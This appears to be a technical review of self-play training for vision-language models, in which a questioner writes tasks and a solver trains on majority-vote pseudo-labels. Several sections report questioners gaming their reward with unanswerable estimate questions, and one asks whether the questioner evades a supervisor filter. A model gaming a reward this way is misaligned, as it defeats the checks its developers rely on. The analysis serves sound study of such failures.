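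The agreement share $c$ is the fraction of the sampled answers that match the pseudo-label. VisPlay calls it confidence, and other papers call it self-consistency. It determines the main part of the questioner's reward:

$$r_{\text{unc}} = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

This reward is 1 when exactly half of the answers agree. It falls linearly as agreement moves away from half, at the same rate in both directions, and reaches 0 when all the answers agree. The idea is that a question is most useful when the solver can answer it sometimes but not reliably.

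A questioner with only this reward could find one question that divides the solver and write it eight times. VisPlay therefore subtracts a penalty for near-duplicates. It groups the eight questions about an image by their BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. The larger a question's group, the more it loses:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{unc}} - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{G}\right)$$

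Here $|C|$ is the number of questions in the group, $G$ is the number of questions about the image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward is zero if the questioner does not put its question between two markers. The reward does not check whether the question makes sense or whether the image contains the answer.

GRPO then updates the questioner by comparing these eight rewards only with each other, so the penalty works only while the questions still vary. If all eight are near-duplicates, the penalty lowers their rewards by the same amount and favours none of them. The penalty also never compares questions about different images, so the questioner can ask the same question about every chart.

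In the second half of the round, the questioner's weights stay fixed and the solver learns. The updated questioner writes new questions for the images, and the solver again answers each one several times, producing a pseudo-label and an agreement share $c$. A gate, a filter that decides which self-generated tasks enter the training data, keeps only questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75. He and colleagues regard questions above this range as too easy to teach much and questions below it as too noisy.

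The solver then answers the remaining questions again, and GRPO reinforces the answers that match the pseudo-label. Since the pseudo-labels are the solver's own most common answers from before this update, it learns to give those answers more often. The next round starts with the updated versions of both roles.

In each round, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for 20 steps per role, and the 7-billion-parameter models trained for 10. The code page for *VisPlay* now recommends 40 or more and warns that the second round may get stuck if the first does not train the solver well.

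A drawback of this alternation is that the questioner spends its half of each round adapting to a solver that is about to change. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) switched roles every 5 steps instead of every 20. Faster switching helps the solver learn sooner, but it also exposes the solver to bad questions sooner. Without a check on question quality, the average benchmark score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.2 to 50.4 in 20 steps, then fell to 44.9 by step 60, compared with 50.0 at step 60 with the longer phases.

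### One image, worked through

Suppose the image is a bar chart of a town's monthly rainfall, and that the solver answers each question ten times, as in RISE. Three invented questions show how the rules work:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Pseudo-label | $c$ | Reward before penalty | Passes the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many months had more than 60 mm of rain? | "4" five times, "5" three times, "3" twice | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
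| Was June wetter than March? | "Yes" eight times, "no" twice | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| How many millimetres fell in the three driest months together? | "95" three times, "90" and "100" twice each, three other answers once each | 95 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |

For the question about June, the calculation is 1 − |2 × 0.8 − 1| = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For the question about the driest months, it is 1 − |2 × 0.3 − 1| = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

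Now suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and that three of the eight questions, including the one in the table, are versions of "How many months had more than 60 mm?" The penalty for each version is 3/8, so the reward for the one in the table falls from 1.0 to 0.625. A question that resembles no other is in a group of one and loses 1/8, which leaves 0.275 for the question about June and 0.475 for the one about the driest months. The repeated question still has the highest reward. Its reward would fall below that of the question about the driest months only if there were at least five versions of it, where the penalty reaches 5/8.

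If the same three questions come up when the solver trains, the one about June is discarded because the solver has little left to learn from it, even though its pseudo-label is probably the most reliable of the three.

The other two questions go into the training data. Suppose the chart shows five months with more than 60 mm of rain, so the pseudo-label of 4 is wrong. If the solver's new answers divide as before, each answer of 4 gets an advantage of +1 and every other answer, including the three correct answers of 5, gets −1, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

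The question about the driest months has a weaker pseudo-label, with three votes out of ten, yet it gives each matching answer a larger advantage. Each of the three answers of 95 gets about +1.53, and each of the other seven gets −0.65. The larger advantage helps when the label is correct and harms when the label is a wrong guess that happened to come up three times.

The solver can improve even though nobody gives it a correct answer. Suppose it reads a chart correctly in half of its attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others. Its most common answer is then correct, and training on that answer makes the correct reading more frequent. The method therefore depends on how often the solver's most common answer is right.

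### Why the reward favours doubtful labels

There is a good reason to reward disagreement, since GRPO learns nothing from a question on which all the answers agree. Under its formula, the average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign, is

$$2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$$

which is largest at $c = 0.5$. A question that divides the solver evenly therefore changes it the most, but this calculation is the same whether the pseudo-label is right or wrong. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes a related criticism.

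A 2026 paper on teaching models to use visual tools notes that the reward measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would help it learn to use a tool.

The problem is clearest with yes/no questions. Agreement on these cannot fall below half, and the reward is highest at exactly half, when the vote is tied and the label is no better than a coin toss. The gate does not remove such questions. If the solver guesses at random ten times, the agreement share falls between 0.5 and 0.7 in 89% of cases, and the question enters the training data. This happens in only 7% of cases when the solver has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt.

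When a question has more possible answers, an agreement share of one half is stronger evidence of correctness, because wrong answers can scatter. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) calculates how much agreement is enough. If the wrong answers divide evenly between two wrong alternatives, the most common answer must be correct once its true share exceeds one half. With three wrong alternatives, the threshold is one third. If the solver always makes the same mistake, even near-total agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

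Khanbayov and Kurban then measured how concentrated the mistakes are in practice, using charts with known answers and three models, including the two Qwen models that VisPlay trains. Where the most common answer was wrong, the mistakes were concentrated enough that agreement would typically have had to exceed about 67% to 75% to guarantee a correct answer. Almost all of VisPlay's gate lies below that range. The threshold may differ somewhat for VisPlay, because they compared answers to eight redrawn versions of each chart, while VisPlay compares repeated answers to a single image.

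Agreement still gives some evidence that an answer is correct. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question from models of 3 to 7 billion weights. The share of answers that agreed correlated with correctness at 0.43, more strongly than any other signal they took from the models' outputs. So a label with eight of ten votes is usually more likely to be correct than one with five, but VisPlay's reward favours the one with five. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, give this preference as the reason VisPlay barely improved the models in their own tests.

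The questioner's reward also falls faster than the learning signal. At $c = 0.8$, the advantages are on average 80% as large as at $c = 0.5$, but the reward has dropped to 40%. A reward that peaked at higher agreement could therefore give more reliable labels while only modestly weakening the learning signal. It would not help with mistakes that the solver makes consistently.

### What the loop did to accuracy and labels

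To examine the training loop, He and colleagues had the questioner from each of three rounds write questions about the same 200 images. The base model and the solver from each round then answered all three sets. Another model, ChatGLM-Flash, estimated how many of the pseudo-labels were correct.

| Questions from | Base model | Round 1 solver | Round 2 solver | Round 3 solver | Correct pseudo-labels (estimate) |
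|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 72% |
| Round 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Round 3 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 61% |

On the first-round questions, accuracy rose from 39.0% for the base model to 49.0% for the third-round solver. The first-round solver also beat the base model by 4 points on questions that the questioner wrote two rounds later, which the solver could not have trained on. Meanwhile, the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 61% by the third round, so about two in five labels rewarded a wrong answer.

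The base model produced the labels, and 72% of them were correct, although it answered only 39% of the questions correctly. A gap of roughly this size is expected if these questions passed the gate, which keeps questions on which between a quarter and three quarters of the answers match the label. Even when the label is correct, many of the individual answers to such a question are wrong.

He and colleagues attribute the fall in label accuracy to harder questions. The table only partly supports this, since the base model's accuracy fell by just 3 points between the first set and the third, and the solver that produced the labels was improving. The base model labelled the first set and scored 39.0% on it. The first-round solver labelled the second set and scored 42.5%, and the second-round solver labelled the third and scored 41.5%. The labelling solver's individual answers were therefore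 no less accurate than at the start, but the labels chosen by vote were 11 points less accurate.

Wrong answers must have been winning more of the votes. This may be because the questioner got better at finding questions on which the vote is close, or because the solver, after training on its own votes, made the same mistakes more consistently. The table is consistent with either explanation or both.

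The half-point steps in the table suggest one question per image, which would give each percentage a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 10-point rise and the 11-point fall are probably real, but the differences between neighbouring rounds could easily be noise.

These questions have no human answer key, so the "ground truth" for the solvers' accuracy probably also came from an AI model. If that model makes the same mistakes as the solver, both the accuracies and the label estimates are too high. As a rough comparison, Heakl and colleagues had people check majority-vote labels on a different set of 500 questions, and 76% of the labels that passed a minimum-agreement filter were correct. That is close to the first-round estimate, although their filter also kept questions on which the solver's answers almost always agreed.

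These measurements concern questions the system wrote for itself. He et al. also report large gains on standard benchmarks, but other groups found smaller gains when they re-ran the method.

### From counting to inference

The questions grew more elaborate from round to round. He and colleagues describe examples from the 3-billion-parameter model as moving from direct observation to comparison and then to multi-step inference. A first-round question about a chest X-ray asks how many lung fields are visible. The second-round question gives the right lung a score of 1 and the left a score of 0, and asks for the difference. A third-round question asks which rib lies on a line about 2.5 cm above the middle of the image.

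A second series of questions is about pictures of skeletons. The first question is which skeleton probably belongs to a bird with hollow bones. The series then compares the angles of dinosaurs' necks, and the last question is which skeleton most likely evolved through flight and which is less likely to have done so.

These questions are more complicated, but some of them are not better tests of vision. The second-round X-ray question can be answered without the image, because 1 minus 0 is always 1. The rib question asks for a distance in centimetres, which the solver cannot measure unless the X-ray includes a scale. A confusing question can make the solver's answers disagree as much as a difficult one can, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. Six chosen examples cannot show how common such questions are, but Xu and colleagues found that without a quality check, fewer than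 10% of the questions in late training were both valid and correctly labelled.

He and colleagues state two main limits. They tested only the Qwen2.5-VL and MiMo-VL families, so they do not know how well the method works on models with 10 billion weights or more. They also have no definitive way to verify the data the system generates, and they leave the accumulation of errors to future work. Each round's labels are chosen by a vote among answers from the solver trained in the previous round, so a wrong answer chosen as a label in one round is more likely to be chosen again in the next.

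## Setting the tasks, and how self-written questions go bad

VisPlay uses images that people collected beforehand and rewards its questioner for writing questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Some other systems can aim for harder tasks because a program works out the correct answer, and some make their own images. These choices also affect how easily a questioner can earn its reward with bad questions.

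### Aiming for tasks the solver sometimes gets right

Under GRPO, a task teaches the solver nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Huang and colleagues give a formal argument for aiming at even odds in R-Zero, the text-only system that VisPlay extends. It compares the current solver $S$ with the best solver $S^*$ that training could reach on a question:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

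The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two solvers answer. $p$ is the current solver's chance of being correct, and $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. The right side is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and it is largest at $p = 0.5$. The right side is only a lower limit on the room for improvement, so it does not prove that questions with $p = 0.5$ teach the most. R-Zero has no answer key, so it replaces $p$ with the agreement share, which can be 0.5 even on a question that has no correct answer.

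R-Zero needs no existing questions. The questioner is instructed to write a competition maths problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. In each round it writes 8,000 candidates, the solver answers each one ten times, and the gate keeps those on which three to seven answers match the most common one. Removing the gate lowered the Qwen3-4B model's average score from 49.1 to 47.4 on maths tests and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous, so the gate removes some bad questions along with the hard ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the questioner when several solvers disagree, instead of relying on how much one solver's answers vary.

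Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid the problem of missing answers by using small Python programs as tasks. One model plays both roles. As questioner it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver then sees part of the task and has to supply the rest:

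- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that produces a given output. Any input that works counts as correct, even if the questioner had a different one in mind.
- In induction, it writes a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Python tests the program on examples that the solver has not seen.

The questioner's reward is $1 - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed. The highest reward therefore goes to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

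| Attempts out of ten that count as right | R-Zero's reward, before penalties | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | Cannot occur | 0 |

"Right" means something different in each column. In Absolute Zero, one success in ten means that the solver found the true answer once, so the task is hard but solvable. In R-Zero, it means that all ten answers were different, and the question may well make no sense. It therefore makes sense for a system that can't check answers to avoid the hardest questions.

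Neither system works directly for an agent that has to operate an unfamiliar website or set of apps, because a model that doesn't know what the tools can do will invent impossible tasks. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the agent explore first. A person provides a profile of the environment, listing the things in it, their attributes and the possible operations. For a game map, it might list roads, buildings and traffic lights, with operations for moving, entering a building and waiting to cross. A language model set to make unusually varied choices first tries many parts of the environment, then follows promising paths further.

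Another model call turns a record of this exploration into a task and extracts the steps that solve it. An agent then replays those steps, and the system drops the task if the replay fails. Because the solution comes before the question, a task can be far too hard for the agent to solve unaided and still have a known solution. The system controls a task's difficulty by counting the objects, attributes and operations in its solution. This count does not depend on the solver's success rate, so a long but routine task may count as hard and teach the agent nothing.

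### How much it helps to train the questioner

A system could skip the questioner's reward and ask an untrained model for questions. Three of the papers test this, including *EvoVid* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the two-role loop to video. An ordinary questioner given a video tends to ask about things visible in a single frame, such as the colour of a car. EvoVid also has the solver answer each question with the frames shuffled, and adds a bonus to the questioner's reward if shuffling lowers the solver's agreement. The bonus favours questions that depend on the order of events, such as whether a man closed the door before he sat down.

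| System, model and test | Base model | Untrained questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, maths | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, maths | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B, code and maths | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| EvoVid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six video tests | 48.0 | 48.1 | 50.0 |

Absolute Zero gained 5.6 of its 7 points even without rewarding the questioner, although the questioner still changed somewhat because it shares its weights with the solver. Variety mattered more, since Absolute Zero normally shows the questioner some past tasks and asks for something different, and without those tasks the score fell to 43.8. In *reproducing absolute zero*, an independent replication posted on the forum LessWrong, the solver's accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 10 points, although the questioner's reward stayed low until step 180.

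R-Zero's smaller model gained much more from a trained questioner. Variety also mattered, since removing the penalty for repeated questions cut the model's maths average from 49.1 to 45.8. In EvoVid, an untrained questioner barely helped three of the four models tested, probably because its questions rarely required watching the video. Training the questioner therefore seems most worthwhile when an untrained one would ask questions that don't exercise the skill the builder wants to improve.

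### Where the pictures come from

Real photographs, charts and scans are the simplest source of training images, and they are the kind of material users will give the model. RISE uses the same collection as VisPlay. But the questioner can only ask about what the collection contains, and someone has to gather a new collection for each new field.

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) also uses existing images but replaces the questions with a game based on "Who Is the Spy?". The players are all copies of one model. Several are civilians, who see the same image, and one is the spy, who sees a blank image. Each player knows its role, and they take turns giving clues about the image. The spy has to bluff using the others' clues, while the civilians try to show that they can see the image without telling the spy too much. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

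In the voting stage, a civilian earns 1 for a correct vote, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.5 for declining to choose. The clue stage has a different reward. If $v_s$ is the number of votes against the spy and $\bar{v}_c$ is the average number against each civilian, the spy receives

$$r_s = -\beta\,(v_s - \bar{v}_c)$$

where $\beta$ here sets the strength of the competition. The civilians share the opposite amount, with an adjustment against any civilian who attracted more votes than average. Suppose there are four civilians, three of whom vote for the spy and one for another civilian. Then $v_s$ is 3 and $\bar{v}_c$ is 0.25, so the spy loses $2.75\beta$ and the civilians gain $2.75\beta$ between them.

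The game has two advantages over self-written questions. The program assigns the roles, so it can check the votes without an answer key. Difficulty also adjusts itself to some extent, because a better spy makes the civilians' task harder. When the civilians find the spy too easily, the system trains the clue stage, and when they fail or abstain too often, it goes back to training the vote. The images are cheap and consist of 2,000 computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, 1,000 charts and 1,000 real-world pictures. But the program can check only who the spy was, not whether the clues are accurate. If every copy of the model misreads a chart in the same way, a false clue about it will arouse no suspicion. The method also assumes that skill at the game carries over to other visual tasks.

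*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) needs no existing images. Three copies of one model act as questioner, coder and solver. The questioner describes a picture and writes two questions about it, an easy one with its answer and a hard one without. The coder turns the description into SVG, a text format for drawings, and a program renders it. For a bar chart of fruit sales that shows twelve apples sold, the easy question might be "How many apples did the shop sell?" and the hard one might be "Which two fruits together outsold the rest?"

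The easy question tests whether the coder drew the picture correctly. If the solver answers "12" from the chart, that bar is probably right. The solver then answers the hard question several times and trains on the majority vote, as in VisPlay. For each drawing that renders, the questioner earns up to 0.5 for correct answers to the easy question and up to 0.5 for splitting the solver's answers to the hard one. The first cap stops the questioner from earning a high reward with easy questions alone. The questioner loses up to 0.15 when more than half of a batch is one kind of picture, such as charts.

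Qwen3-VL-8B's average score over ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.1 after 40 steps, so a model can learn something about real images from its own drawings. But the easy question checks only one detail, and the coder may have drawn another bar wrongly. SVG also suits charts and geometry much better than photographs or medical scans.

The systems therefore differ in what they assume somebody else will provide:

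| System | Tasks | Source of the answer | What people provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Self-written maths problems | Majority vote | An instruction describing the problems |
| Absolute Zero | Self-written programs | Running the program | Python, three task types and one trivial starting program |
| AgentEvolver | Tasks found by exploring | Steps recorded while exploring | A sandbox, an environment profile and user preferences |
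| VisPlay, RISE | Questions about real images | Majority vote | The image collection |
| Vision-Zero | A game about an image | The roles in the game | Images and the rules |
| MM-Zero | Questions about self-made drawings | Majority vote for the hard question | A renderer and a choice of picture types |

All of them also rely on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. Absolute Zero needs one that can write working Python, and MM-Zero needs one that can write code that draws images.

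### How the questions go bad

Xu and colleagues found in their work on RISE that a questioner rewarded only for making the solver's answers disagree drifted towards asking for estimates of quantities or physical values that cannot be determined from a single image. An invented example is "How many litres of water are in this lake?" The solver has to guess, so its answers vary and the question looks difficult. Asking for an estimate is an easier way to earn the reward than writing a hard question about how two objects in the picture are related, which requires the questioner to understand the picture first.

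This makes the questions vague, unanswerable or only loosely connected to the image, and narrows their types towards counting and maths. VisPlay's penalty for repetition does little to prevent either problem because it compares wording. For example, a question about how many litres a lake holds and one about how many kilograms a truck weighs share few phrases, but both ask for a blind guess.

As mentioned earlier, the share of valid and correctly labelled questions fell below 10% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, also without a quality check, it fell only to about 30%, so the decay depends a good deal on the model.

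Text-only questions also get worse. Huang and colleagues took 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. They attribute the decline to harder questions, but as with VisPlay, that cannot fully explain it. The unchanged base model scored 48.0% on the first set and 52.5% on the second, so the second set was, if anything, slightly easier.

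In a separate analysis of the same model, with Gemini as the judge, Huang and colleagues put label accuracy at 71.0% in the first round and 48.8% in the third. Both analyses show a clear fall, but the exact level of accuracy is uncertain. They used different samples, which may account for part of the gap between their figures.

### RISE's three remedies

RISE keeps the two roles and the majority vote but changes three parts of the loop. First, it shortens each role's turn from 20 steps to 5 while keeping the total amount of training the same.

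Shorter turns are not always better. Xu and colleagues compared four turn lengths on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the validity check but without the skill bonus. After 20 steps, switching at every step gave the highest average, 50.9, compared with 50.6 for turns of 5 steps. By step 60, its average had slipped to 50.7, while turns of 5 steps had reached 51.7. They suggest that with constant switching, the questioner targets brief weaknesses in the solver, and the solver has too little time to learn from one set of questions before the next arrives.

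The second change is a supervisor, which is the current solver with a different instruction. It first checks whether a question is clear, concerns the image, can be answered from the image alone and matches the skill the questioner labeled it with. Later it checks whether the majority answer is correct. The solver trains only on questions that pass both checks and have an agreement share between 0.3 and 0.8.

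The third change is a bonus for neglected skills. The questioner labels each question with one of six skills: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, maths and counting, or science and technology. If $n_k$ is the number of recent questions labelled with skill $k$, and $\bar{n}$ is the average over the six skills, the bonus is

$$b(k) = \max\left(\frac{\bar{n} - n_k}{\bar{n}},\; 0\right)$$

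Suppose the last 600 questions include 300 on maths and counting, 40 on logical reasoning and 20 on science and technology. The average is 100 per skill. A new question on logical reasoning gets a bonus of (100 − 40) / 100 = 0.6, and one on science and technology gets 0.8. A new maths question gets no bonus, but no penalty either. RISE then balances the training data directly by taking roughly equal numbers of questions from each skill.

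The questioner's full reward combines these parts:

$$r = \min(c,\, 1-c) + 0.2\,v + 0.2\,b(k)$$

Here $c$ is the agreement share, and $v$ is 1 if the supervisor accepts the question and 0 if it doesn't. A question in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

Xu and colleagues intend the validity term to stop the questioner from earning a high reward merely by confusing the solver, but the term is too small to do that alone. Leaving the skill bonus aside, a meaningless question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns 0.5, while a valid question with 80% agreement earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An invalid question can also earn the skill bonus. If the questioner labels a counting question as science, it may lose 0.2 for the mismatch but recover most of that through the bonus. The filter on the solver's training data is essential because the reward still encourages some bad questions.

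### Which remedy did the work

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of the remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size. The base model scored 48.17.

| Version | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long turns, no supervisor | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Short turns, no supervisor | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Long turns, supervisor | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
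| Short turns, supervisor | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE (with skill balancing) | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

With short turns and no supervisor, performance collapsed late in training to more than 3 points below the base model. The drop was largest on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, where the score fell from 52.5 to 41.2 between steps 40 and 60. The average over all seven benchmarks had barely moved between steps 20 and 40, so it gave no warning.

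The supervisor helped more when the roles alternated quickly. At step 60 it added 6.9 points with short turns and 0.8 with long ones. With the supervisor in place, short turns added 0.9 points and skill balancing another 0.6. Both gains are small, and skill balancing added only 0.1 at step 40, so the evidence that skill balancing helps this model is weak. No version used skill balancing without the supervisor, so the table does not show whether more varied questions alone would have prevented the collapse.

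On Qwen3-VL-8B, full RISE scored 57.4 at step 60, up from 53.4 for the base model. Removing skill balancing lowered the score to 56.4, removing the supervisor to 56.2, and returning to long turns to 55.7. The model did not collapse without the supervisor, which fits with its higher share of usable questions. The validity check is a safeguard for a weak base model but seems to be a modest improvement for a stronger one.

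### How far the solver can check its own work

Using the solver as supervisor removes the need for another model, but the supervisor will tend to make the same mistakes as the solver. Xu and colleagues kept the questioner out of the judging so that it could not approve its own questions. A related experiment with R-Zero supports keeping the roles apart. When a single set of weights both wrote and solved the questions, 63.4% of the pseudo-labels were correct in the first round, compared with 71.0% for separate models. By the third round, these figures had fallen to 32.6% and 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

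RISE avoids this for the questions but not for the answers, because the solver judges its own majority-vote answers. A solver that consistently misreads a certain kind of chart will probably approve the misreading. The check on whether a question makes sense is more trustworthy, because the solver can notice that a picture has no scale without being able to measure anything in it.

Xu and colleagues tested the supervisor while training Qwen3-VL-8B, using a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to decide which questions were invalid or had wrong answers. For most of the training, the supervisor caught about 90% of the bad samples (its recall). Only about 70% of the samples it rejected were actually bad (its precision), so it also discarded many good ones. They accept this loss because new questions are easy to generate and bad training data does more harm. Recall did not decline during training, which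 suggests that the questioner had not learned to get bad samples past the supervisor within 60 steps.

The share of bad questions left after filtering depends on how many were bad to begin with, as well as on these figures. Suppose the questioner writes 1,000 questions and half are bad. With a recall of 90%, the supervisor catches 450 of the 500. With a precision of 70%, it must reject about 643 questions in total, which leaves 357, of which 50 are bad. That is 14%, down from 50%. If 700 of the 1,000 are bad, the same recall and precision mean that it catches 630 and rejects 900. Of the 100 that remain, 70 are bad, which is the same share as before, so the filter has only shrunk the data.

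The test also used the stronger of the two models. Nobody has reported the same figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the questions decayed most, although the supervisor improved that model's benchmark scores. The judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the supervisor and may share some of its blind spots, in which case the true recall is lower than 90%. Anyone who copies this design should have people check a random sample of the questions the supervisor accepted, and repeat the check as training continues.

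## Getting answers to train on without human labels

RISE's supervisor can discard a doubtful label but cannot replace it with a better one. If the solver usually misreads a certain kind of chart, the supervisor can at most keep those charts out of training. To learn to read them correctly, the solver needs answers from a source other than its own usual answers.

Yang and colleagues sort rewards by the evidence behind them, and warn that correlated errors become a bigger risk as that evidence becomes less independent. The same comparison works for pseudo-labels:

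| Source of the answer | The answer is right if | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The solver's most common answer is correct | Any mistake that the solver makes more often than it answers correctly |
| A model acting as judge | The judge can recognise a correct answer | Mistakes that the judge shares |
| Running code | The program defines the task | Pointless tasks with correct answers |
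| Consistency under a known change | The first prediction was correct | Predictions that are wrong in the same way both times |
| A program run on a description of the image | The description is accurate and complete where the program reads it | Misread values and missing objects |

Running code gives the most reliable answers. In Absolute Zero, the output of a Python program is correct by definition. But no program defines what a photograph shows, so systems that learn from images have to use one of the other sources or combine several.

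### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the solver picks the correct one with probability $p$ on each attempt. With an odd number of attempts $n$, the vote is right when more than half of the attempts are. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard formula, which comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and assumes that the votes are independent:

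$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote of five can succeed in three ways:

- Three attempts are right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- Four are right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- All five are right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is about 68%. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 32%. With 101 attempts, the figures become about 98% and 2%. More votes therefore make the label more reliable on questions the solver usually gets right and less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong.

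A solver's accuracy is normally an average over many questions, and its errors cluster on some of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on five questions out of eight and a 10% chance on the other three. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote over five attempts gives the correct label for only 62% of the questions, hardly better than a single attempt. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which each voter is right less than half the time. In this example, that share is 37.5%.

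*Odds Law* also gives the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated votes are worth, judged by how much the vote share varies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

The correlation $\gamma$ measures how strongly the votes tend to be right or wrong together. In this example it is 0.625, so five votes are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that above 1.6.

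Voting can pick the right answer even when most votes are wrong, if the question has more than two possible answers and the wrong votes are spread among several of them. But Khanbayov and Kurban's tests on charts suggest that wrong readings often give the same answer.

### Other models as voters and judges

Polling several different models does not fully solve this, because they also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, compared with about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

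*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. These results show that a second model does not necessarily provide independent evidence for an answer, though the exact figures may not carry over from text to images.

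Unlike a voter, a judge only has to recognise a correct answer, which helps when checking is easier than solving. It helps less when the hard part is reading the image, since the judge may misread it in the same way as the solver. A judge that chooses among the solver's answers also cannot pick the correct one if the solver never gave it.

### Rewarding partial agreement

A majority vote normally gives one answer the full reward and the others nothing. Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, reward each answer according to how many of the others match it. The solver answers each question five times, and an answer $y$ with a share $p(y)$ of the samples earns

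$$r(y) = p(y)^{0.7}$$

minus a small penalty for writing too much before the answer. Suppose three samples say 12 and two say 14. Under an all-or-nothing vote, the rewards are 1 and 0. Under EvoLMM's rule they are about 0.70 and 0.53. If 14 is correct, it now loses much less ground to the wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.3 across eight benchmarks before training, 65.0 after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 66.6 after training with the graded one. Thawakar and colleagues explain that the solver's early answers about images vary so much that an all-or-nothing reward is often zero.

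EvoLMM's questioner also has a slightly safer target than VisPlay's. Its reward depends on the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread. With five samples, the reward is close to its maximum of 1 when three agree and the other two each give a different answer, and it falls to about 0.81 when the answers split three to two. The questioner therefore earns slightly more for questions on which the minority answers differ from each other, which is when a vote is most trustworthy. But the solver still gets the highest reward for the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

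*iReasoner* (Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha, 2026) extends this idea to the reasoning. Two attempts can reach the same answer by different routes, and one route may include a false claim about the image. iReasoner takes the attempts that gave the majority answer and divides each into numbered steps. It turns the text of each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averages the vectors across attempts for step 1, step 2 and so on. An attempt gets a larger bonus when its steps are close to these averages. Early steps count the most because they usually describe what is in the image, and the bonus shrinks when the majority is small.

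Rewarding the steps alone raised the average over the same eight benchmarks by only about 0.2 points. Rewarding agreement on the answers raised it by 1.2, and using both raised it by 1.5. The step reward also ignores word order, because each vector is an average over the words in the step. For example, "the red bar is taller than the blue bar" and "the blue bar is taller than the red bar" have the same vector.

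Sunil and colleagues report that the majority answer was correct in about 76% of early training steps and 93% of late ones, while label accuracy in VisPlay fell. Easier questions may explain part of this rise, since the share of attempts that agreed with the majority also grew. They acknowledge that when the majority is confidently wrong, rewarding matching steps can reinforce the faulty reasoning as well as the answer.

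### Changing the input in a known way

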